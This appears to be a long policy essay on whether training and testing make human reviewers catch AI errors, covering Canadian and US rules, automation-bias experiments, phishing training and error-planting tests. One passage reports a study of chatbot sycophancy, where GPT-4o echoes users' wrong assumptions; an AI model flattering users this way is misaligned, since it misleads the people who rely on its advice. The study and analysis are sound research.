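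An assessment shows which requirements a system has to meet. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning system for managing workload scored 30 points, which would be about 18% on today's scale. The document puts the system at level I, which requires no peer review, no notice to clients, and no direct human involvement in decisions. The questionnaire appears to have generated this list of requirements. Under the 2023 directive, the training requirement at this level would also be "None".

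Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of federal pay cases. The department rated the assistant at level II while it was still designing the prototype. The 2023 row required only documentation at that level. Yet the people who work with such an assistant need to notice when it has misread a case, because an error could leave a colleague with the wrong salary. The role-based training that the draft proposed would suit them much better. The department may train them thoroughly whatever the rule requires.

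An outsider would have trouble finding out. The 2023 directive required departments to publish the assessment, the peer review or a summary of it, and information on how effectively and efficiently the system met the programme's objectives, but nothing about training. A citizen could learn from the portal that a system was at level III and infer that staff had to complete courses, but would have to ask the department whether they had. Even a figure on effectiveness might not help, because the benefits agency could truthfully report that its model had halved the time needed to find a fraudulent claim without mentioning how many honest claimants its caseworkers had failed to protect.

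Newer guidance makes the same distinction between people and systems. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026), departments should measure the performance of AI systems throughout their life cycle. For employees, the guide points to courses, events and communities of practice that can develop AI literacy. It does advise departments not to invest in technology unless they have the capacity to understand and maintain it. This is a kind of competence condition, but it applies to the department as a whole and includes no test.

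### Training and assessment in the United States

The main American rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, roughly, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A fraud model whose flags stop benefit payments would very probably qualify. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. It must also ensure that the people who operate the system are adequately trained and assessed.

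The American rule goes a step beyond the Canadian training row because it requires "assessment" as well as training. A list of course completions would meet only half of the requirement. But the memorandum sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. One agency might ask its caseworkers to find the wrong flags among 20 old claims, while another might count a five-question quiz at the end of a video. Both could call the result an assessment, but only the first would give much evidence of whether a caseworker can catch an error.

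The duty also doesn't require agencies to show how well their caseworkers catch errors. An agency could test the model together with its caseworkers before deployment, under their normal workload, which is much of what Green recommends. But it could also test the model and the caseworkers separately, and never learn how many of the model's errors the caseworkers miss.

The memorandum was still in use a year after its publication. The Department of Commerce's *AI at Work* (2026), the transcript of a training course dated 1 April 2026, cites it, along with an executive order and directives from the government's personnel office, as grounds for requiring all the department's federal employees to complete an introductory course on AI awareness. The stated aim is a workforce that is ready for AI. The course covers how AI works, what to watch out for and how to use it safely.

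The Department of Commerce published the transcript, so outsiders can judge the content, which a completion record would not let them do. But this is general training for everyone, comparable to what an EU employer might do under Article 4. It cannot show that an official who relies on an AI system to decide about a particular company or person understands that system's typical errors, or how the department assesses the operators of any high-impact AI it may have.

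### The proof each government asks of itself

To satisfy Canada's 2023 directive at level III, the benefits agency would need a manual and a completed course for each of its 40 caseworkers. At level IV, it would also need a way to verify completion and a schedule for repeating the course. To satisfy the American memorandum, it would also need the results of an assessment of its own choosing. Neither government would require the agency to find out that its caseworkers miss four in five wrong flags.

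Canada required more proof of training as the stakes rose, up to a record of completion. The American rule requires a competence assessment for high-impact systems but defines it loosely. The EU's Article 26 requires competence and does not mention assessment, but neither a list of completed courses under the Canadian rule nor an easy quiz under the American one would establish that competence.

A government can correct its own departments directly, whereas a regulator usually has little direct view of a private company. In Canada, the Secretariat oversees compliance, a senior official answers for each system, and outside experts review the riskier ones. A government might use this to defend a lighter rule for its departments, but public bodies' poor record of noticing when their reviewers fail weakens that argument. In Robodebt and at the Polish employment offices, managers helped to cause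 the problem, so a minister who relied on their assurances would have learned little about it.

Canada could strengthen its rule by building on existing requirements. Departments already have to monitor the outcomes of their systems, and at level IV at least two experts have to review the system unless the department publishes its specifications in a journal. The Treasury Board could ask those experts to test the staff who will make the final decisions on a sample of old cases, and to repeat the test once the system is in use. For a department with 40 reviewers, this would take perhaps a few days of their time, which seems modest for decisions that the directive describes as irreversible.

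## Whether training changes what reviewers do

Training can change how people deal with an AI system's mistakes, but in most experiments the improvement was small or absent, and one short course made people reject more of the system's correct answers. The largest improvement came from a small study in which people practised on a system that failed, but they improved only on the kind of failure they had practised on. Legislators who require reviewer training presumably expect trained reviewers to catch more errors, so it matters which kinds of training have achieved this.

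The benefits agency could test the course by giving it to 20 of its 40 caseworkers, chosen at random, planting wrong flags among everybody's files and comparing the share of them that each group catches a few months later. Published experiments rarely resemble the job this closely. Most of the participants are pupils, students or professionals who work through a few test cases.

### Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course

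The most relevant recent trial on professionals is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, so it was much more thorough than the agency's 90 minutes of training.

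Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual medical sources. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations shown to half the physicians. Three other physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received which version.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Using the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group used it.

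Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Only three of the six cases contained an error, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. However, the comparison group had correct advice on every case. A physician who spotted all three errors would still have had to work out those diagnoses unaided, and might have scored lower than a colleague who was given the right answer. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect missing help rather than automation bias. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to distinguish the two effects.

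The trial also cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points overall, but made no difference if they would also have lost 14. The researchers would have needed to give correct advice to some untrained physicians and flawed advice to others, then compare their loss with that of the trained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation, since all of them had AI training.

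Expertise in the subject itself seems to help, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

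This suggests that the agency might gain more from assigning experienced fraud investigators to the flags than from sending novices on an AI course. But it is not an experiment on training, because radiologists can't be randomly assigned 15 years of practice. Even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms where the suggestion was wrong.

### Trained and untrained people compared

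*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) compared people with and without the training. Puppart and Aru gave 36 final-year pupils in Estonia eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong for half of the puzzles. Before starting, 19 pupils read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

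The trained pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

At the benefits agency, 800 of the 1,000 weekly flags are correct. If the same changes carried over from the experiment, the caseworkers would catch about 14 more wrong flags a week but overturn about 142 more correct ones. The experiment used maths puzzles, so these exact numbers are unlikely to hold, but the example shows why a course that only makes reviewers distrust the system can do more harm than good when the system is usually right.

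The paper's title is stronger than the data support. With so few pupils, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points in the acceptance of wrong answers to a rise of about 13. The pupils also spent an average of only 4.3 minutes on the text, so an employer could fairly reply that its own course is longer.

A longer course had better results in an experiment by Clerc and colleagues (2026) with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some of the pupils attended a two-hour workshop that combined facts about generative AI with practical skills, and two days later all of them worked on science problems with an AI system's help. The workshop group solved more problems correctly, rejected more prompts that were too vague, and more often asked follow-up questions when they needed to. They were also better at recognising good answers, whereas Puppart and Aru's pupils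 had got worse at this. The results may differ because of the practical training, but they may also differ because of the pupils' ages, the tasks or the length of training.

Earlier experiments with short texts were also more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which a brief warning that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, and a 2023 study in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. They suggest that people may trust these experiments' simulated systems differently from ChatGPT. The 2021 warning also told people when the system was likely to fail, which is more specific than a general account of AI's limitations.

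### Courses on how to use the tool

Many employers will want a course that helps staff get more out of AI, which can conflict with teaching them to review its output. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment in which 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed the case to be hard for GPT-4, with a spreadsheet that was misleading without a careful reading of some interview notes. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

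| | Correct recommendation | Average time | Score for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the training materials | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants given the training materials worked fastest and wrote the most coherent recommendations, but they were also wrong most often. The 11-point gap in accuracy between them and the consultants who used AI without the materials is not quite large enough to rule out chance. A rough calculation puts the effect of the materials between a 22-point loss and a 1-point gain in accuracy. The same materials slightly improved the quality of work on another set of tasks, which GPT-4 could do well. The training therefore taught people something useful, but there is no sign that it helped them notice when GPT-4 was wrong.

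A current model might well solve the brand case. The problem would then arise with harder cases, where the consultants would have even less reason to expect an error.

Training on a specific weakness of an AI system can also change how people use it without improving their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. They asked 60 adults with little chatbot experience to rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then after a discussion with GPT-4o. Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to leave their assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence.

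After the specialised training, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat a participant's wrong item at the same place in the ranking. But these participants' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's, and the chatbot repeated about as many errors overall in both groups. Both groups had some training, so the experiment does not show how either course compares with no training. The experiment is most relevant to reviewers who discuss a case with an AI assistant. If a caseworker tells the assistant that she suspects fraud, it may repeat her suspicion as advice, and a lesson on neutral prompts might not be enough to prevent this.

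### Telling people about errors and letting them practise

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a hypothetical auditor's checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act, which includes checking that the reviewer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust" AI outputs. A deployer could tick this box after showing reviewers a single slide about automation bias. An older experiment shows that such a warning can achieve little on its own.

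For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. They later excluded one student. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

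In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Only told that the aid might fail | Told, and practised with a failing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

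Practice made a large difference the first time the aid missed a fault. Each group had about ten people, so the true effect could be considerably smaller, but the difference was statistically significant. By the second missed fault, the students who had only heard a warning had nearly caught up, apparently because they had learned more from the first miss than from the warning.

The last row is more worrying for course designers. Both groups had been warned, but neither had practised on a wrong diagnosis, and about three in four students followed the one they were given. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found the reverse pattern. Students who had practised on wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had missed. People seem to learn to distrust one part of a system while still trusting the rest.

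The benefits agency's practice files would therefore have to include wrong flags, because the caseworkers' mistake is to approve them. The files might also need to cover each common cause of a wrong flag, because caseworkers who have practised on mistaken identities may not look harder at income that the model has counted twice. The experiments did not test distinctions this fine, however.

Even careful checking may not be enough. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, one in five had looked at all the information needed to see that it was wrong. They presumably misread that information or gave the aid's diagnosis too much weight, so a course that teaches people to look at the relevant information would not have helped them.

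*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from the older research that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with Bahner and colleagues' results if "prevented" means eliminated. A deployer would be satisfied with less than that, since a course that halved missed errors would be well worth 90 minutes.

General appeals to distrust AI have done no better in recent work. TRR 318, a German research programme, reports two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which participants classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI system that became less reliable during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

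### Why feedback matters more than a warning

People can adjust quickly when they find out that the system was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they relied less on inaccurate advice. The researchers point out that such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, because people mostly ask AI about things they do not know and may learn the right answer late or never. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a study of 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) also found that those who saw more errors used the AI less. They expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

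Using a system less is different from catching its errors, as the Estonian pupils showed. Anthis and colleagues gave participants a system that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and at 50% it may well be sensible to avoid it. Caseworkers cannot avoid the system, because they have to decide which flags to reject. They need feedback on particular decisions as well as a general sense of how often the model fails.

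The agency's caseworkers seldom hear about the wrong flags they approve. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than experience of it working. Sending caseworkers the outcomes of appeals might therefore teach them more than a second course.

### Mandatory phishing training at UC San Diego Health

Phishing offers a much larger test of whether completed training predicts behaviour. Phishing emails are fraudulent messages meant to get the recipient to click a link or hand over a password. Many employers require annual training against them and keep completion records. They also send staff simulated phishing emails, so they know who is fooled.

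Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Every employee had to complete an online security course of videos and short quizzes once a year. On average, 83.7% had done so in the year before a given test.

How recently employees had completed the course made no detectable difference to whether they clicked on a fake email. For every 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), so if anything, employees became very slightly less likely to click over time. Those who had finished it within the last month did about as well as those who were overdue, so completion dates were of almost no use in predicting who would click.

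This does not prove that the course was useless. Nearly everyone had taken it at some point, so the study compares recent training with older training rather than with none. If the course had given employees a permanent skill, the analysis would have missed it. Ho and colleagues assume, with some grounds, that the benefit would fade. In earlier studies, gains in security quiz scores disappeared after four or five months, and in one study after a single month. A permanent effect would be unusual, but the data cannot exclude it.

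The organisation also tested a second kind of training, this time with an untrained group. It randomly divided employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, people who clicked on a fake email saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or adapted to that email. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

The trained groups' click rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower. Click rates depended far more on how convincing the email was. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. After eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

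The effect was small partly because employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one without finishing. But each additional plain text page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

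Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that the interactive exercises taught people something. They argue that if careful employees were simply more likely to finish any training, the plain pages should also have shown a benefit. This is reasonable but not decisive. Finishing an interactive exercise meant answering every question, so it may have selected for conscientious people more strongly than clicking a button under a text did. Also, employees could complete many training pages only by falling for many fake emails, which probably explains at least part of the bad result for the plain pages.

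Other large studies also found little benefit. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which those who received the training clicked more often than those who did not. A later, smaller study by some of the same researchers found a modest improvement, but an email that only warned of consequences worked equally well, so the training may have served mainly as a reminder. Positive results came mostly from laboratories, where volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on material that employees close within seconds.

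### How far the comparison with phishing goes

The comparison applies best to the value of a completion record. At UC San Diego Health, the course was mandatory and relevant and the record was accurate, yet the date on the record did not predict the behaviour the course was meant to change. The benefits agency's 40 rows could easily be as uninformative, and the agency has no test like the hospital's fake emails to find out.

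It carries over less well to the size of the effect, for three reasons. The caseworker should be more willing to learn to review flags than employees are to learn to spot phishing, because reviewing flags is her job rather than a distraction from it. A fraud model probably makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, which makes them easier to teach than the tricks of an attacker who looks for whatever fools people. UC San Diego Health also assured employees that their results would not affect their employment, so a deployer that held reviewers accountable might see a stronger response, good or bad.

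Other differences make the caseworker's position harder. An employee can usually deal with a suspicious email safely by ignoring it. The easiest thing for a caseworker to do is approve the flag, and if the flag is wrong, an honest person loses her payment. Phishing emails also often contain visible clues, such as an odd sender address, while a wrong fraud flag may look exactly like a correct one until someone compares it with the file.

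If the pop-up training's proportional effect carried over, it would help few claimants. A reduction of about 10% in the odds of a mistake would lower the number of wrongly approved flags from 160 to about 157 a week. Training designed for reviewers could well do better, but an employer that expects much more from an online course should probably have some evidence from its own staff.

### What a course based on this evidence would contain

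The length of a course seems to matter less than what people do in it. Physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after twenty hours of training, while three 20-minute practice sessions, in which the aid missed two of ten faults, were enough to change what engineering students noticed. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the second at least had a comparison group that did not get the practice. The evidence is weakest on how long any benefit lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. A deployer that repeats its course once a year is relying on the benefit lasting much longer than these experiments measured.

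Much of the content that European authorities suggest resembles the less successful training. The Commission's minimum for Article 4 is a general understanding of AI and its risks, and Puppart and Aru's text covered similar material. Their pupils felt better informed afterwards about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so they would probably have rated the course well. The German regulator also suggests then moving on to the organisation's own systems and particular roles, which at least allows practice on real cases.

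The EDPS checklist comes closest to the training that worked. It includes exercises based on known failures, and the Dutch authority's draft adds feedback on reviewers' accuracy. For the benefits agency, this would mean giving caseworkers a mix of old claims, some that the model got wrong and some that it got right. Caseworkers would decide each claim as they normally do and then learn the correct answer. The agency would repeat the exercise with different claims every few months.

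## Whether reviewers' competence can be measured

An employer can measure how well its reviewers catch a system's errors, but not with the usual AI literacy tests. If reviewers handle many similar cases, their employer can plant known errors in their work and count how many they catch. People who think a training record should be enough can argue that if no good test of competence exists, the law cannot require test results, and "necessary competence" in Article 26 has to mean whatever a deployer can plausibly write down. That argument is largely right about general literacy tests but much weaker for reviewers who can be tested with planted errors.

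### The missing evidence on literacy programmes

The argument's best support is *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a policy brief by Velasco, Pal and Schneider for the think tank interface, dated 25 August 2026. In the PDF, they report that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme, public or private, producing the "sufficient level" of literacy that the original Article 4 required. The PDF still treats the article's softer wording as a proposal. The web version, which interface updated for the amended law, does not contain this finding and only calls for validated assessment methods.

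Velasco and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Employers mostly buy courses that make staff more productive, while the law concerns how systems fail. Nobody accredits the courses, so a provider can sell one without checking whether anybody learns from it. And researchers developed the existing tests for students and the general public rather than people at work.

The finding is less damning than it sounds, because nobody could have shown that a course produced a "sufficient level" of literacy while that level was undefined. The trials with failing aids showed that some kinds of training change how people deal with a system's errors, but those trials did not evaluate a workplace literacy programme.

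Both versions of the brief sort people into three cumulative tiers and match each tier with a form of documentation:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the employer documents |
|---|---|---|
| L0, baseline | Everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors | Awareness training or an equivalent measure |
| L1, operational | People whose jobs require them to use AI systems | Training on those systems, with a written explanation of how it fits their roles and the risks |
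| L2, oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | A competence assessment and the assignment to oversight, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

The benefits agency's caseworkers would be in the top tier. Velasco and colleagues call for a competence assessment, but they also advise against certificates until someone has developed a validated way to measure learning, since a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous. The two recommendations are compatible if the assessment is a local test for one job. The agency can test whether its caseworkers recognise this particular model's wrong flags without claiming that their scores would be valid at a bank.

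### What people say about their own AI literacy

Most AI literacy scales rely on people's ratings of their own ability. Lintner (2024), in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, found 16 scales that researchers had validated to some extent. Of these, 13 use self-ratings and three use questions with right and wrong answers.

AILS, one of the self-rating scales, has 12 statements that people mark from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* lists examples, including "I always comply with ethical principles when using AI applications or products". Another is about being able to judge an AI product's capabilities and limitations after using it for a while. A caseworker who approves every flag could sincerely agree with both statements.

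People's ratings of their own AI literacy have little to do with what they know. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers a self-rating questionnaire and a multiple-choice test. Correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at the highest correlation, self-ratings would account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. Forty-three teachers rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, while another 59 rated themselves low and scored near the average.

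In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that compared self-ratings with test scores and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.16). All three came from the same research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc and colleagues' experiment at a French school, pupils' self-ratings predicted neither how they managed their use of the AI system nor how well they did on the final task.

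Questions about specific habits may be more useful. Verí describes a 13-item scale on how people verify AI answers and reflect on their use of AI. People with higher scores were more accurate at judging claims in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. However, these participants had no reason to exaggerate, while a caseworker who could lose her post over a low score would have one, and she could easily guess which answers her employer wanted.

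### Tests with right and wrong answers

Knowledge tests are harder to fake, and there are more of them than when Lintner did his review. A newer one, AICOS-S, has only 12 questions. Its developers gave it to 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. The developers treat 4 and 11 as the marks for low and high scores, but these marks compare someone with other adults and don't show whether they can do a job. Verí found no validated pass mark for the workplace.

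Such tests can still be informative. According to Verí, students' scores on GLAT, a 20-question test about generative AI, predicted their performance on tasks with an AI system better than their self-ratings did. But the questions often have little to do with a reviewer's work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' questions, test-takers choose which of four tasks about a video game calls for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. A caseworker could answer this correctly without knowing why a fraud model confuses two claimants with the same name.

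Lintner found two further gaps that would matter in a legal dispute. Nobody had tested any of the 16 scales for measurement error, which is how far a person's score can be off by chance. Without that figure, an employer cannot tell whether someone who missed the pass mark by one point lacks ability or had bad luck. Nobody had checked whether the scales work equally well across cultures either, which is a problem for a law that applies in 27 countries.

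A test closer to the job might measure competence better. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports on two groups of 13 people trained to use AI systems as part of a US Navy robotics programme. The trainees improved clearly on quizzes about the course but not on a general AI literacy test. Some of the general test's questions were out of date. One assumed that people could recognise an AI by its failure to understand irony.

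For the second group, Bogart and colleagues also wrote questions about naval scenarios. In one, a model predicts landing gear failures, but engineers have described many past failures only as a "mechanical issue", and the trainee has to work out how this affects the model. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.61 with performance on a practical task in which participants selected and labelled images to train a model, compared with 0.43 for the general test. On another task, collecting and organising a dataset, the general test had the higher correlation, at 0.51 against 0.39. Only ten people had a full set of results, so even the 0.61 is compatible with anything from roughly zero to 0.9. Testing people on situations from their own work makes sense, but this study is too small to show how much it helps.

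Even fewer tests are available for people who supervise AI agents. Verí found no validated test that covers the whole job, which includes limiting an agent's permissions, noticing when its plan no longer fits, returning to a safe state, and checking that it did what it reported. An employer that wanted to test these skills together would have to write its own scenarios.

### How to plant errors

The agency can also measure what caseworkers do, rather than what they know. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. If agencies reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions would reach the simulation's target with a correction rate of 60%, and 21 would reach it with a rate of 100%. The results therefore depend partly on the correction rate, which agencies could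 measure instead of guessing.

At the benefits agency, a measurement with planted errors might go like this:

1. Investigators pick old claims that the model flagged and a full investigation later resolved. Some of the claimants turned out to be honest, so the flag was wrong, and others had committed fraud.
2. Two people who did not work on those claims check that a careful caseworker could reach the right answer from the file.
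3. The agency changes names and dates and puts the claims in the ordinary queue, with the original flags attached. The weekly target and the signature rule apply as usual.
4. Caseworkers decide each claim without knowing that it is a test. Software intercepts the decision before it affects a payment or sends a letter.
5. The agency records the decision and then tells the caseworker whether it was right.
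6. It calculates two figures, the share of wrong flags that caseworkers overturned and the share of correct flags that they overturned.

The second step is easy to underestimate. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether 12 experts would notice errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They altered 34 ratings but later discarded eight as invalid, for example because the experts did not clearly agree on the right rating. If the benefits agency planted 33 wrong flags and a quarter turned out to be correct or impossible to judge, a perfect caseworker might overturn only about 25.

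The catch rate also depends on which errors the agency plants, so an agency that wanted a high rate could plant only glaring ones. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its ratings. They caught 44% of the valid planted errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the ratings that were right. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off on a five-point scale and 55% of those that were four points off.

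Missing information is particularly hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. The best system caught 71, but Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence could have scored well. Seven errors escaped every system, and Litvak had made each of them by deleting something from the paper. Although the test did not involve human reviewers, the agency would be wise to include claims where the clue is a missing document.

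### More suspicion or better judgement

A catch rate can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a caseworker at the agency catches 60% of wrong flags before a course and 80% afterwards, but the share of correct flags she overturns also rises, from 10% to 24%.

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from her readiness to say that something is wrong. Imagine that each file leaves the caseworker with a certain amount of doubt about the flag. Wrong flags cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, and she overturns a flag when her doubt passes some cut-off. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"):

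d′ = z(share of wrong flags overturned) − z(share of correct flags overturned)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For this caseworker:

- Before the course: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53
- After the course: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.24) = 0.84 + 0.71 = 1.55

A d′ of 0 would mean that she could not tell wrong flags from correct ones. Hers has barely changed. She overturns more flags because she now needs less doubt to do so, which means that the course made her more distrustful but hardly better at telling which flags are wrong. The short text that made Estonian pupils reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers seems to have had a similar effect.

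Out of 1,000 flags, of which 200 are wrong, she would stop payments to 40 honest claimants instead of 80, but she would overturn 192 correct flags instead of 80. The agency might accept this trade if it thinks suspending an honest person's income is much worse than letting a fraudulent payment continue. But it could probably have achieved the same result with a one-line instruction to overturn a flag when in doubt.

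Override rates would not show any of this. Before the course, she overturned 200 of the 1,000 flags, the same number as were wrong, so her override rate would look perfect even though 80 of her overrides were mistakes and she approved 80 wrong flags. After the course, her override rate is 35%, which could mean that she has become more careful or too suspicious, or that the model has got worse. A log of overrides, such as Canada's 2024 draft would have required, is not enough to tell which explanation is right unless someone also establishes which flags were wrong.

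The same calculation gives a surprising result for the agency as a whole:

| | Wrong flags overturned | Correct flags overturned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one caseworker, before the course | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| The one caseworker, after the course | 80% | 24% | 1.55 |
| All 40 caseworkers at present | 20% | 1.25% | 1.40 |
| All 40, with twice the time and no signature rule | 60% | 3.75% | 2.03 |

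As a group, the 40 caseworkers are almost as good at telling wrong flags from correct ones as their better colleague. They miss far more wrong flags because they overturn a flag only when they are nearly certain, as one might expect when overturning takes extra time and a signature. More knowledge about AI would do little to change that. With more time and no signature rule, they overturn more flags and also judge them better, presumably because they can read the files. These figures are rough, since they pool 40 people and are based on assumed bell curves, but they suggest that giving caseworkers more time and dropping the signature rule would help, which a test of AI knowledge would not have shown.

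### How many planted errors it takes

To judge one caseworker, the agency needs more planted errors than it might expect. Suppose it wants to know whether her catch rate is 80% rather than 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of passing someone whose true rate is 60%, and wants an 80% chance of passing someone whose true rate is 80%. This takes about 33 planted errors:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 33

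She would have to catch at least 25 of the 33 planted errors to pass. One in five caseworkers whose true catch rate is 80% would fail, so the agency should look into a failure before it removes anyone from the job. At two planted errors a week, the test would take about four months.

The 33 cases test her against a fixed standard. To show that a course had raised her catch rate from 60% to 80%, the agency would need about 64 planted errors before the course and another 64 after it, because chance affects both measurements. It would also need flags known to be correct to measure her false alarms. With about 38 of these, it could distinguish a false-alarm rate of 24% from one of 10%.

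Testing all 40 caseworkers on 33 wrong and 38 correct flags each would take 2,840 files, or a little over 5% of a year's work. Measuring the group as a whole takes far less. The 200 planted errors in the earlier example would take up less than half a percent of the year and give a catch rate to within about six percentage points. A law could therefore require the agency to report how well its oversight works without adding much work, even if individual results took much longer to collect.

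### Jobs that already require such proof

Airports have tested screeners with planted errors for many years, typically by projecting fictional threats onto the X-ray images of 1 to 4% of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose results fall below a threshold.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They asked how many projections a screener must see before her score reflects her own ability rather than which pictures she happened to get. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching 0.8 took 214 projections on average. A quarter of the screeners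 saw too few in the first half-year, and about 82% saw too few in the last.

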